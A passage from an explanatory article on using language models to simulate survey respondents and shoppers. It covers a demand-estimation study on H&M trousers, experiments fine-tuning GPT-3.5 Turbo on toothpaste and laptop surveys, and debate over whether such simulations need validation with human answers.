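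Huang and Wang also corrected each probability before mixing. They converted a probability q into log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), multiplied the result by b, added a, and converted it back to a probability. With invented values of a = −3 and b = 0.5, a probability of 90% becomes 13% and one of 60% becomes 6%. Because b must be positive, the correction changes the probabilities but keeps the model's ranking of products and prices.

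Huang and Wang fitted the model to real sales data for 60 pairs of trousers and tested it on 40 others. Its predictions of daily sales were off by 1.38 units on average. The average error was 1.44 units, about 4% higher, both without the log-odds correction and for a conventional model that used numerical summaries of the same pictures and descriptions. The sales data leave out days on which a product sold nothing, which they allowed for in the fitting.

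Their pricing test is much weaker evidence. The sales records do not show what would have happened at other prices, so Huang and Wang used their own fitted simulator to generate the "true" demand. With about 73 sales observations, the method chose prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue under that demand. The test therefore shows that the method can relearn its own demand curves from little data, but not that H&M would have earned more.

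### Training the model on earlier surveys

Fine-tuning models on human data sharply reduced the error in the grocery experiment, most of all with unblinded prompts, but one model trained on household surveys still simulated lower spending when income rose. To test how far the benefit extends beyond the training survey, Brand and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one survey and tested it on another. They turned each person's answer to each question into a sample prompt and reply, which gave about 3,600 examples per survey.

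Training on human survey data mostly corrected the model's answers within a product category. After training on a survey about ordinary toothpaste, the model's willingness to pay for fluoride fell to about the human level. Its values for cucumber and pancake flavours, which the survey had not mentioned, changed from positive to negative. The cucumber value came within 30% of the human one, but the discount for pancake was $2.40, compared with about $7.00 for people. Training on a laptop survey brought the value of a built-in projector, also absent from the training survey, close to the human estimate, although GPT-4o got about as close without survey training. The model still preferred smaller screens.

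Training the model on laptop survey data made its answers about tablets worse. Its values for brand, storage and memory moved further from the human ones, and its value for a larger screen took the wrong sign. Brand and colleagues suggest this happened partly because, although the two products share the same features, the tablets had no more memory or storage than the most basic laptops in the training survey, so the model had to extrapolate below the range it was trained on. As described earlier, training also failed to reproduce the differences between customer segments.

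A company with a toothpaste survey from last year could therefore use fine-tuning to screen new flavours, but using the same model for mouthwash would be unwise. Unlike the average-gap correction, fine-tuning has no guarantee, and checking it requires new human answers about the product being tested.

### Theory, supplement or data

Horton and colleagues think simulations resemble economic theory more than data, and nobody expects a theory to be unbiased. An economist who wonders why large firms pay more than small ones builds a simple model, sees what it leaves out and tries again. A simulated job seeker who accepts a lower starting wage at a large firm, and mentions the risk of layoffs, might suggest a mechanism to study in the same way. Horton and colleagues add that trained social scientists are poor at forecasting the results of experiments, so a simulation can be useful without being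 very accurate.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) treat simulating subjects as a measurement problem and call for a validation sample of human answers whenever a researcher uses a model to measure something. In their tests, the choice of model or prompt changed the size, sign and statistical significance of the estimates. The tests classified financial news and bills in Congress and did not simulate shoppers, but the range of values for fluoride shows the same sensitivity. They conclude that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but can't fully replace it.

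Brand and colleagues take a position between these two. They see simulations as a supplement to human studies, and suggest that companies use them to narrow down ideas before testing the remaining ones on people. Two of the three researchers work at Microsoft, which makes one of the laptops in their surveys.

Horton and colleagues agree with Ludwig and colleagues that unbiased estimates require human data, and they recommend prediction-powered inference to researchers who already plan to collect some. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, over how useful a simulation is when no human answers exist. In that case, Horton and colleagues would first find agents that match people in a related setting and then use them in the new one. Their financial interest in Expected Parrot gives them a stake in the answer, and Horton also advises Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

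The proposal depends on knowing which settings are related. Laptops and tablets seem closely related, but a model trained on one did worse on the other. Toothpaste flavours were similar enough for the training to carry over.

Using simulations only for pilots does not remove the risk either, because the follow-up human test catches only some of the mistakes. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo put a positive value on pancake-flavoured toothpaste and a negative one on a larger laptop screen. A company that screened ideas with it would have tested the toothpaste on real shoppers and learned from one survey that they didn't want it. But it would have dropped the larger screen, which people did want, before any survey could reveal the error.
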